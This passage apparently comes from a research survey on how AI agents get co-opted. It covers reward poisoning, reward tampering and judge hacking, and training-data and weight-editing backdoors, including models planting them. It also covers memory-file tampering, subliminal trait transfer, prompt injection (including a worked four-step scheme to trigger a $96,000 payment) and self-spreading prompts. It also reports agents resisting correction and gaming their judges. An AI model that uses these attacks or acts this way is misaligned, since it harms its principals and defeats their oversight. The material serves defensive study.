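The figures 1.645 and 1.282 are the standard normal values for 5% and 90%. The test therefore needs about 140 observations, or about 170 if it looks for shifts in either direction. If the company has to estimate the normal average from a clean sample of the same size, it needs about 275 observations in each sample. A victim that kept accepting early while the company collected 140 observations would lose about 56 in true reward.

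The attacker gains only a little by making smaller changes. It has to shift each score by more than 0.2 to reverse their order, and a shift of 0.2 takes about 214 observations to detect. It could instead lower only the score for holding out, by 0.5, but a company that monitored both scores would detect the change after about 35 observations of the altered one. Those observations could take a while to collect, because the attack teaches the victim to stop holding out.

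If the noise comes from the market, it matters more than the size of the shift, because a second, trusted channel that scores the same purchases will show the same ups and downs. The two scores will then differ by exactly 0.25 on the first purchase, so comparing individual records reveals the shift much faster than comparing averages.

Without a trusted reference, no number of observations is enough to detect the poisoning. An honest market where holding out really scores 0.75 and accepting early really scores 0.85 would produce exactly the same data as the poisoned one. A test that raises an alarm 5% of the time in the honest market will therefore also raise one 5% of the time in the poisoned market, however long it runs. The agent's records can serve as a reference only if they predate the attack, and even then a sudden shift might be a real change in prices.

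### Agents that protect their reward function

An agent might also guard its own reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues study when an agent has an incentive to interfere with its reward process. They use causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Arrows show what affects what. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. Even when such a path exists, the agent may not have the incentive.

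The paper separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Changing the purchasing agent's formula so that high prices score well would be tampering with the function, while recording a $38 purchase as $30 would be tampering with the inputs, because the unchanged formula would score a false price. One of the paper's own examples is a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived.

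The paper compares designs in a small grid world where an agent should collect diamonds. The reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but the user will correct it if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles. A standard learner, which is designed to maximize observed reward, changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds and then collects both.

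The alternative is to have the agent evaluate its plans by its current reward function. Rewriting the function then earns it nothing directly, but its future actions will still follow whatever function it has at that point. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to preserve its current function, so that its later actions will serve its present objective. The paper calls this agent TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions, so it has no incentive to protect or change the function.

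An agent that protects its reward function may also resist correction, which is a serious drawback. In the grid world, the TI-considering agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because a correction would stop it from doing so. The TI-ignoring agent lets the user correct it and collects diamonds as intended. The paper concludes that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

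In another design, direct learning, the agent treats what the user does or says as evidence about the intended reward, and has no separate reward function to protect. It will seek out a trustworthy user to learn more. But it relies on its designer's assumptions about how the evidence relates to the user's wishes, and it may ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative.

To counter input tampering, the paper proposes calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that covers its camera with a picture of a diamond still believes there is no diamond, so the picture doesn't increase its reward. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

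### When a second agent chooses the corruption

Both papers mainly concern errors in the reward channel and an agent's own tampering. The supplier's agent is a different kind of threat, and some results apply to it better than others.

The impossibility results still apply in full when an attacker causes the corruption. The no-free-lunch proof does not depend on the source of the corruption, and an attacker that can vary its corruption over time has more options than one limited to the model's fixed function. The detection argument holds for the same reason.

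The guarantees for independent sources depend on a limit to how many sources are corrupt. Faulty sensors usually fail separately, but an attacker will look for a way to corrupt several sources at once. A majority vote among seven records of a price can withstand three false ones, but if four of the records come from the same database, an attacker with the password to that database can outvote the other three. The protection therefore depends on how many separate break-ins the attacker would need. The guarantee for random choice among high-scoring states already allows for the worst possible placement of corrupt states, so it holds against an intelligent attacker as long as the attacker cannot corrupt more states than assumed.

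The designs against reward tampering remove the victim's incentive to tamper and leave the attacker's untouched. In a diagram with both agents, a path would run from the attacker's decision through the victim's reward function and the victim's later actions to the attacker's payoff. No change to the victim's planning removes that path. The designs do affect how the victim would respond:

| Design of the victim | Behaviour in the grid world | Likely response to an attacker that rewrites its reward function |
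|---|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Rewrites the function and collects both rocks and diamonds | May cooperate, if the new function pays more |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists if it can foresee the change, as it would resist its principal |
| TI-ignoring | Accepts correction and collects diamonds | Does not resist, and then pursues the attacker's objective |
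| Direct learning | Visits the user and collects diamonds | Has no such function, but forged evidence may mislead it |

The TI-ignoring agent is the safest in the grid world and among the easiest to co-opt, because it accepts any update. Its principal has to control who can send updates, for instance by requiring a signature that the agent cannot produce or bypass. The agent then stays correctable without having to distinguish legitimate updates from attacks.

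A second agent also weakens an assumption behind these designs, that the reward function is private and cannot directly affect the world. If the supplier's agent can read the purchasing agent's reward function, it will bargain differently depending on what it finds, so the purchasing agent might benefit from having a different function. The paper gives a similar case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Rewards based on beliefs don't protect the victim either if the attacker controls everything the victim observes, because the beliefs will be false too.

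### Judges manipulated by the models they score

Developers increasingly use one language model to score another during training, which makes the reward channel itself an AI system. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the quality the developer wants, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases (such as a preference for long or flattering answers), and ε is random noise. Training rewards the model for raising J. In this account, reward hacking occurs when the model raises J by raising B instead of r_true.

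*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports an extreme case. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was supposed to reward answers that matched a reference solution. The model in training collapsed into writing short phrases that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge consistently rewarded them even though it had the correct answer for comparison. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that models trained with reinforcement learning can easily exploit mathematics judges that have had no special preparation for the task.

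A model in training can learn to exploit a judge without understanding it or intending to deceive it. If the model happens to produce an answer that the judge wrongly rewards, training makes that kind of answer more common. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which weaknesses a model will find, partly by measuring how often a judge accepts various worthless answers. Its experiments use judges that accept at least one such answer about 10% of the time. The researchers start the model off giving a particular type of worthless answer in about 4% of its responses, which produces roughly one undeserved reward per training step, or 300 over the whole run. A deliberately flawed judge had been exploited at about that scale.

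An attacker could do what the researchers did. If it knew a judge's weakness and could add examples to the model's earlier training data, it could make the model produce the rewarded phrase often enough for reinforcement learning to make the phrase more frequent. It would not need to change the reward function or the judge. Hidden triggers planted through training text are a related danger, but in this attack the developer's own reward would strengthen the behaviour.

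In all these cases the judge keeps its weights and instructions, so nobody has co-opted it in the sense used here. Its mistakes are closer to what Manheim calls adversarial optimisation. The model it trains does stop serving its principal's goal, but this counts as co-option only if another agent caused it.

The developer cannot tell from a rising judge score whether r_true or B caused the increase, for the same reason that the purchasing agent's scores do not expose the poisoning. To tell them apart, the developer needs a reference that the model in training cannot influence. For mathematics, it would be enough to check a random sample of answers exactly, and the collapsed model would fail immediately. For essays or advice, the reference might have to be human graders, who are slower and have their own biases. A second AI judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first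 judge's.

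## Altering an agent's weights, memory or host system

Once the purchasing agent has finished training, corrupting its rewards usually has no effect. An attacker can still poison the text its next version will learn from, edit its weights, change the files it rereads, or take control of the computer it runs on.

### Poisoned training text

Poisoning requires the least access. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so the supplier's agent could plant text by publishing it. The agent could not control whether a developer collected the text or filtered it out. But if a developer trained a model on the text, the effect would be in the weights of every copy of that model.

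Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

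The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as noticeable degradation, and the successful attacks caused rises of more than 200.

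Gibberish is a very simple behaviour that an attacker could use to sabotage a model at a chosen moment, but a model that produces gibberish isn't pursuing anybody's goal. Souly and colleagues also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In a third experiment, they poisoned the fine-tuning (additional training on a smaller data set) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

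They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also left open whether complex behaviours need more documents. Bargaining well with everyone except one supplier is much more complex than producing gibberish, so 250 documents may not be enough to teach it to a purchasing agent.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

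In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they appeared safe in tests while keeping the hidden behaviour.

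Later attempts to reproduce this with Llama models had mixed results. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on the training algorithm used to plant it. In some runs, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as training continued.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in tool-using agents built on the model Qwen3-8B. A trigger, such as a place name or formal language, made an agent delete a file, change a password or transfer money. These backdoors are closer to co-option than ones that produce gibberish, because the agent uses its tools to carry out a task the attacker chose. The researchers then tested a defence for someone who doesn't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and trains the agent to stop responding to it, which may also remove the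 original backdoor.

Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's. After the defender trained away the second backdoor, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 measured cases. An attacker can weaken the defence by planting several backdoors together, which reduced the share erased in the first step to about 36%. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of a cleaned agent, although the agent no longer acted on it.

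These results are encouraging, but they come from one fairly small model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that security researchers have not agreed on a practical defence that works at scale.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker that can write to the model file can alter the weights without waiting for a training run. It might get this access at the developer, at a site that distributes models, or on the company's own server.

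In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested whether one AI system could make such an edit to another. They gave five language models the weights of a target network and a written description of the backdoor to add. The models could inspect and change the weights, but could not run the target network, see examples of its task, or compute gradients, which ordinary training uses to decide how to adjust each weight.

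The targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, an image classifier, and a version of Qwen that sorts news articles and has about 494 million parameters. All five editors planted a working backdoor in the digit network, where changing six parameters could be enough, but only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded with all three targets. Its backdoors worked on every test input that contained the trigger. In one Qwen model, Astra changed 119,300 parameters, or 0.02% of the total. Adding the word "flag" to an article then made the model classify it as sport, while accuracy on ordinary articles fell only from 94.79% to 94.50%.

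In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash more help, including labelled examples and a way to run the target model. DeepSeek planted backdoors in three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. When a particular symbol followed a positive review, the edited models called the review negative 99.2% of the time. An average run took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74.

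One kind of edit available to DeepSeek was

W′ = W + αuvᵀ

W is a matrix of weights in one layer, u and v are lists of numbers, and α sets the size of the change. When the layer receives an internal state x, the edit shifts its output by α(v · x)u. The attacker needs a v that matches the state the trigger produces, and a u that pushes the model towards the attacker's answer. If α is 10, and v · x is 0.01 for an ordinary review and 1 for a review with the trigger, the edit shifts the output by 0.1u for the ordinary review and 10u for the one with the trigger.

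A string that resembles the trigger might give a value of 0.5 and also change the answer. This problem raised errors on similar strings by 25 to 55 percentage points in DeepSeek's first attempts, but DeepSeek reduced the increase to less than 4 points by testing and revising its edits. The finished models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general ability, so a company that ran only those tests would probably not notice the edits.

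An edit lasts as long as anyone uses the altered file or a copy of it. Comparing the file with a trusted original immediately reveals even a six-parameter change, but a company whose only copy came from the attacker has no trusted original to compare it with.

The victims in both studies were making classifications, so the edits were direct hacking that changed their answers without giving them a new goal. Wang and colleagues also describe Lazarus, a method that reprograms a few dormant neurons so that a language-model agent takes malicious actions when triggered. This method is stronger evidence that weight editing can co-opt an agent. A coding agent helped Lazarus's developers discover its central idea. In Wang's and Liu's experiments, people chose the backdoor and told the editing model to plant it.

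### Memory and configuration files

An attacker can produce similar behaviour without changing the weights. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, defines a latent backdoor as a property of the whole system:

p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1, and p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) otherwise

Here p is the probability that the system takes action a. This probability depends on the current input x, the environment e (such as retrieved documents), the memory m, and the state of the harness h, the software that connects the model to its tools. T is 1 when the trigger is present. This conditional rule can be stored in the weights or in memory, for example as a note that the purchasing agent should accept any price for a certain product code.

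Agents that maintain their own files are especially exposed to this. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. OpenClaw keeps an agent's operating instructions, persona and user profile in text files, and puts them into the model's context at every turn. The agent can edit all these files and its long-term memory. An attacker that can persuade the agent to edit them therefore doesn't need a password to the machine.

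Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents with email accounts and unrestricted command-line access fail. They impersonated people and planted text in the agents' memory or in outside documents, among other methods. The researchers report that some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some passed unsafe practices to other agents. They also report partial system takeovers. Other attempts failed, including one where an agent refused to help with email spoofing. Humans carried out these attacks, but another agent could send the same messages.

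OpenClaw also prompts each agent every half hour to follow a checklist in one of its files, so an instruction added to the checklist could take effect without another message from the attacker. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, however, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents rarely used them to act independently.

Huang and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which the attacker plants malicious examples in an agent's memory or document database. The agent retrieves them only when a request contains a trigger, and the attacker does not have to train the model.

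A note planted in an agent's memory survives a model upgrade because the new model reads the same file. Whether the agent's goal changes depends on what the attacker writes. A false record of an agreed price only misinforms a purchasing agent, but a line in its standing instructions that favours one supplier changes part of what serves as its goal. Editing such instructions may be the simplest way to co-opt a language-model agent, since changing one sentence can be enough.

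### The host computer and the output path

An attacker with administrator access to the purchasing agent's computer can use all the routes above if the model and its files are stored there. As Matsuoka points out, the harness supplies the prompts, memory, tools, passwords and approval rules, so the attacker can change any of these without persuading the model. It could also shut the agent down and run its own program under the agent's name. The company would then be dealing with an impostor, and the original agent's goal would be unchanged.

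An attacker gains less by controlling the output path. Changing orders in transit does not change the purchasing agent's goal, and the false orders stop when the attacker loses access. But if the agent reads the confirmations, it may record the inflated price as normal and start its next negotiation from there. The attack has then corrupted the agent's memory too, so the effects can outlast the attacker's access.

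Matsuoka warns that repairing one part of a system can leave the attack in place elsewhere. For the purchasing agent, the options would look like this:

| What the company replaces | What this removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model file | A backdoor in the weights, if the new file is clean | False notes, altered instructions, an intruder on the machine |
| The memory | False notes | A backdoor in the weights, altered instructions |
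| The agent software and its settings | Altered instructions and tools | A backdoor in the weights, false notes |
| The whole machine | The intruder's programs | Stolen passwords, and anything restored from a contaminated backup |

The last row is a particular problem if the agent's own account can change the backups. Matsuoka's main scenario combines a dormant implant, a trigger that reaches many agents, and enough authority to destroy data and backups. Researchers have demonstrated the individual steps, but he found no public record of an attack completing the whole sequence by 5 August 2026.

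### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from another model without any visible poison in its training text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In their experiments, a teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that the preference transferred when both models came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

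A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the student starts with the original weights, and the teacher has the same weights plus a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

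Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. The overlap may be small and does not guarantee that the student acquires the trait. If the student starts from different weights, the same Δ may have a quite different effect on its network, so the argument fails.

Later experiments have found some transfer between different base models, but it is usually much weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers about animals, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that small models could acquire preferences from teachers with different starting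 weights, training data, size or architecture. Among students whose preference was stronger than that of every comparison student, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, but only 0.8 when the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the difference by proposing that the student learns an internal direction that pushes it towards the trait. Part of this direction is specific to the teacher's model, so it transfers poorly to other models.

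Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it largely depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the training prompt and in 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so the effect depends on the details of training but does not require LoRA.

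Dubiński and colleagues showed that a teacher model can pass more than simple preferences to a student. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a female name and for none with a male name, although its training data contained neither names nor French. In another experiment, they pushed a teacher towards cheating in a chess game that it could win only by hacking. A student trained on that teacher's numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

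An unintended transfer can still be goal co-option, because the working definition used here does not require intent. A liking for owls is hardly a goal, but a tendency to win by hacking is closer to one if it leads the student to cheat at tasks its principal wanted done honestly. The teacher would satisfy Manheim's 2019 definition only if it also controlled a system the student relied on. His category of accidental steering fits better, because it does not require anyone to foresee the result.

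The choice of defence still depends on whether the transfer is accidental or deliberate. A developer can reduce accidental transfer by using a teacher from a different model family. But an attacker who knew the developer's base model could fine-tune a copy of it, use the copy to generate harmless-looking data, and publish the data for the developer to find.

### A model that helps to train its successor

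A model that helps train its successor has access to several of these routes at once. It might write training examples, grade the successor's answers or write the training software. If it could also write to the finished model file, it could edit the weights, as Astra did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose the current purchasing agent writes 100,000 practice negotiations to train the next version. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, and that would be 0.25% of this data set. A more complex behaviour might need many more examples, but the agent could include them. The developer could search the negotiations for suspicious content but might miss a subliminal signal, which does not have to mention the trait it transmits.

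Subliminal transfer could be strong if developers train the successor from the same base model, and should be weaker if they start again with new weights. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which ordinary prose carried traits between model families. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also reports that misalignment passed through benign text written by a different model family, though the effect was strongest within one family. Tang and colleagues point to the growing use of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word, so the teacher can influence the student without writing any of the training text.

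Experiments have shown that traits can pass from a teacher model to its student by accident, and that a model can plant a backdoor when told to. A model deliberately passing its own goals to its successor remains hypothetical. Dubiński and colleagues were motivated partly by the possibility that models could pass on secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty behaves well except when it can subtly promote a particular person or government. They tested artificial substitutes because real cases are difficult to produce and measure. Their student models showed the traits less strongly than the teachers did, so an inherited goal might fade over several generations unless training reinforced it.

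Developers' risk reports and system cards (the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks) can assess how likely a model is to tamper with its successor, but this is different from observing an effect on the successor. To look for an effect, a developer could train two otherwise identical successors, one on the suspect model's data and one on data from a trusted model, and compare them. Dubiński and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the chess experiment. Their control students, trained on numbers from ordinary teachers or from teachers pushed in random directions, hacked in at most 7.3% of games. A clear difference would show that the suspect model had influenced its successor, but the developer would need separate evidence, such as records of the model's reasoning while it wrote the data, to tell whether the influence was deliberate.

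## Redirecting an agent through messages

An attacker that cannot reach an agent's weights, memory or computer can still send it messages. A language-model agent reads its instructions and messages from others in one stream of text, so a message can change what the agent does without altering its software.

### How a model works out who is speaking

Developers try to separate orders from information with role tags, which mark the different parts of the text a model reads. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes five standard roles: the system prompt, the user, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and tool output such as web pages or emails. The system prompt has more authority than the user, and the model should use tool output as information without obeying it. There is no role for a colleague's agent, so its messages have to arrive under one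 of these five.

A model could resist an order hidden in a web page by recognising that the text is tool output, or by recognising the order as a familiar kind of attack. A model that relies on familiar patterns will fail once the attacker finds new wording, but one that knows the text's source can ignore even an attack nobody has seen before. Ye and colleagues wanted to know which method current models use.

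They built a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at each token (a word or part of one) and estimates which role the model takes it to have. To train it, they took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in all five tags in turn. The words were the same every time, so the probe could learn only what the tags do to the internal state. For a token t with internal state h_t, the score for the user role is

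Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

and the other roles have similar scores.

The researchers then tried the probe on a conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. It still scored 83% when they removed every tag, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text. The model was classifying text by its style, and the tags had little effect. They also took text that real users had typed, labelled it as tool output, and repeated the test in four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The text scored 76 to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output.

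Ye and colleagues tested whether this confusion leads to hijacking by running 1,000 attempts on an agent asked to summarise a web page. Each page contained the same order to upload a private file, set in one of 212 framings. They scored how strongly the model took the order for user text and grouped the attempts by that score. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. Simply claiming that the text came from the user often raised the score. The 24% of framings that made this claim included all of the top-scoring 5%.

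Injections that imitated the model's own reasoning worked better still. In a separate test of 100 attacks, ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b (26%). Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. In chat tests, absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%), but restating the forged reasoning in a different style cut success from 61% to 10%.

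Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections by memorising attacks. Their evidence is good for the fairly small models they probed, but larger models may track sources better, or may have memorised enough attacks to be hard to fool in practice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against single agents built on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

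A rate of 0.5% protects an agent only if the attacker has few chances. If the attempts were independent, 200 of them would give

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from its failures and a model that resists one wording may resist similar ones. In the competition, though, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, so persistence kept paying.

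### From a quotation to a payment

Suppose the purchasing agent can pay for single orders, but only the company's accounts agent can pay in advance. The supplier's agent sends a quotation containing a sentence that reads like a decision by the company's management to pay now for next year's paper, 2,000 cartons at $48. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The purchasing agent's email tool returns the quotation, and the agent software adds it to the context with a tool tag.
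2. The sentence sounds like an order from the user, so the model treats it as one. The advance payment becomes part of the purchasing agent's task.
3. The purchasing agent cannot make the payment itself. It writes to the accounts agent in its own words, giving the quantity, the price and the supplier's bank details.
4. The accounts agent receives an ordinary request from a colleague. It has authority to pay in advance, the bank accepts its credentials, and $96,000 leaves the company's account.

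The third step removes much of the evidence. A filter might have caught the supplier's sentence, but the accounts agent never receives that sentence. An and colleagues observe that messages from a compromised agent often lack the patterns found in earlier attacks and can look just like harmless ones. In their formula, m = π(I, P, M, T), I stands for instructions from both the user and other agents. The accounts agent's I now includes the supplier's order, although nobody has changed π or the agent's role (P), memory (M) or tools (T).

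The accounts agent is the confused deputy here, so its permissions determine how much damage the message can do. If it could pay no more than $5,000 without a human signature, the same message would have cost the company much less.

### Measurements on teams of agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured such attacks on a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. One agent coordinated the others, which retrieved filings, ran calculations, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. They defined 14 kinds of attack and prepared 50 malicious texts for each. They ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate of the three. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope.

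Four kinds of injection from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time on average. One imitates the format of system messages, and another floods the receiving agent with so much text that its instructions drop out of the context window. Cascades through the coordinating agent succeeded 28% of the time, averaged over three kinds: sending work to the wrong agent, corrupting the combined result, and preventing the coordinator from ending a compromised job. Instructions hidden in tool output succeeded more often than either, 43% of the time.

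The 31% rate comes from 200 texts and the 28% rate from 150, so the margins of error are roughly 6 and 7 percentage points, and the difference between the rates may be due to chance. The researchers also reworked texts that failed in early rounds, so the rates apply to a persistent attacker.

The 31% may also overstate the risk from an outsider. Paul and Nandy describe some of these attacks as starting from an agent already compromised. If that holds for all of them, an outsider must first compromise one agent through a tool and then use its message to redirect the next. If these steps succeed 43% and 31% of the time, and are independent, the outsider's chance of success is 0.43 × 0.31, or about 13%.

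An attack relayed through a chain of agents can also succeed where a direct attack would fail. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed that malicious web content could hijack the coordination of several multi-agent frameworks, so that a trusted coordinator told another agent to run the attacker's code. This worked even when the individual agents refused harmful requests.

An and colleagues tested more systems and found that success rates depended heavily on the system and the task. Each of their 28 attacks aimed to hijack the team into carrying out the attacker's instruction, disrupt its work, or extract confidential information. With GPT-4o-mini, hijacking succeeded in none of the medical cases on the CAMEL system and in every coding case on MetaGPT and LLM Debate. CAMEL's apparent safety was partly due to poor performance. It answered only 7% of the medical questions correctly without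 any attack, and An and colleagues explain that it may simply have failed to carry out the injected instructions.

The shape of the network explained less about a system's resistance to attack than earlier work had assumed. The systems CAMEL and AgentVerse have the same number of agents but very different resistance. Systems with a critic, an agent that looks for faults in the others' work, tended to be safer. A stronger model did not guarantee a safer team, as GPT-4o was easier to attack than GPT-4o-mini, especially when the aim was disruption.

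An and colleagues also measured how far an attack travels inside a team. They weight the success rate for each possible malicious agent by its distance from the final answer:

PVI = Σ (Lᵢ / ΣL) × ASRᵢ

Lᵢ is the number of steps from agent i to the final answer, and ASRᵢ is how often an attack starting from agent i succeeds. If three agents are one, two and three steps from the answer, and attacks from them succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, the plain average is 60%, but the index is (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3)/6 = 50%. The index is lower because the attack weakens as it passes through more agents.

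Some published success rates come from very few runs. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) ran most of their multi-agent tests three to five times. A request for a secret key, passed through a coordinating agent, failed in all five runs, but repeating the request up to 15 times succeeded in three of five runs. Five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%.

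In a larger test of 106 flight-booking tasks, Qiao and colleagues changed only the descriptions that agents use to advertise themselves to a coordinator. The coordinator chose the agent with the more positive description about 98% of the time. A malicious agent could therefore attract work by describing itself positively, without injecting any instructions.

These rates have different denominators and different definitions of success:

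| Study | What the researchers attacked | Size | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy | One six-agent team, highest rate of three models | 50 texts for each of 14 kinds of attack | An agent acted outside its scope | 31% between agents, 28% through the coordinator |
| An and colleagues | Six multi-agent systems, one malicious agent in each | 1,356 cases | The team's final response met the attacker's aim | 0 to 100% |
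| Ye and colleagues | A single agent reading a web page | 1,000 attempts | The agent uploaded a private file | 2 to 70%, by degree of role confusion |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Single agents on 13 models | About 272,000 attempts | In most scenarios, the agent did the harmful act and its reply concealed it | 0.5 to 8.5%, by model |

The competition's success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Its 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for judging. They could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack. The competition's main figure of 3.2% includes every failed draft, whereas Paul and Nandy dropped or improved many of their failures before counting.

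The models also differ in age. Paul and Nandy used models from 2024, and An and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen model. The competition included the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, which had more training against injection. So the gap between 31% and 0.5% is weak evidence about whether teams are more vulnerable than single agents. To find out, researchers would have to run the same attacks on the same model both alone and in a team.

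### Prompts that copy themselves

An injected text can spread like a computer worm if it includes an instruction to repeat it in later messages. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, which spread between AI email assistants and was named after a 1988 internet worm. In the same year, Lee and Tiwari described Prompt Infection and, according to Paul and Nandy, showed that one compromised agent could pass malicious instructions to every agent it communicated with.

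Whether such a prompt keeps spreading depends on a simple product:

R = k × q

Here k is the number of new agents that each infected agent writes to, and q is the chance that a recipient both obeys the prompt and copies it. The infection grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below. If q is 0.31, R is 0.93 when each infected agent writes to three others and 1.24 when it writes to four. Paul and Nandy measured their 31% without requiring the victim to copy anything, so q for their team would probably be lower. A modest improvement in resistance could stop a worm in a small team, but if each infected agent writes to hundreds of others, the worm could keep spreading even if q were only 1%.

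Later work suggests that q varies widely between systems. An and colleagues tested CORBA, a contagious prompt from 2025 that wastes a team's computing resources. When they changed only the agents' role descriptions and kept the network fixed, CORBA went from almost always succeeding to being largely ineffective. In Qiao and colleagues' small group chats, one agent revealed its secret but the others did not repeat it.

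Morris II and Prompt Infection showed that prompts can self-replicate, but they used models that developers have since replaced. The competition's low rates do not show whether a similar prompt would still spread, because participants attacked one agent at a time and none of the agents could infect another.

### Models that jailbreak models

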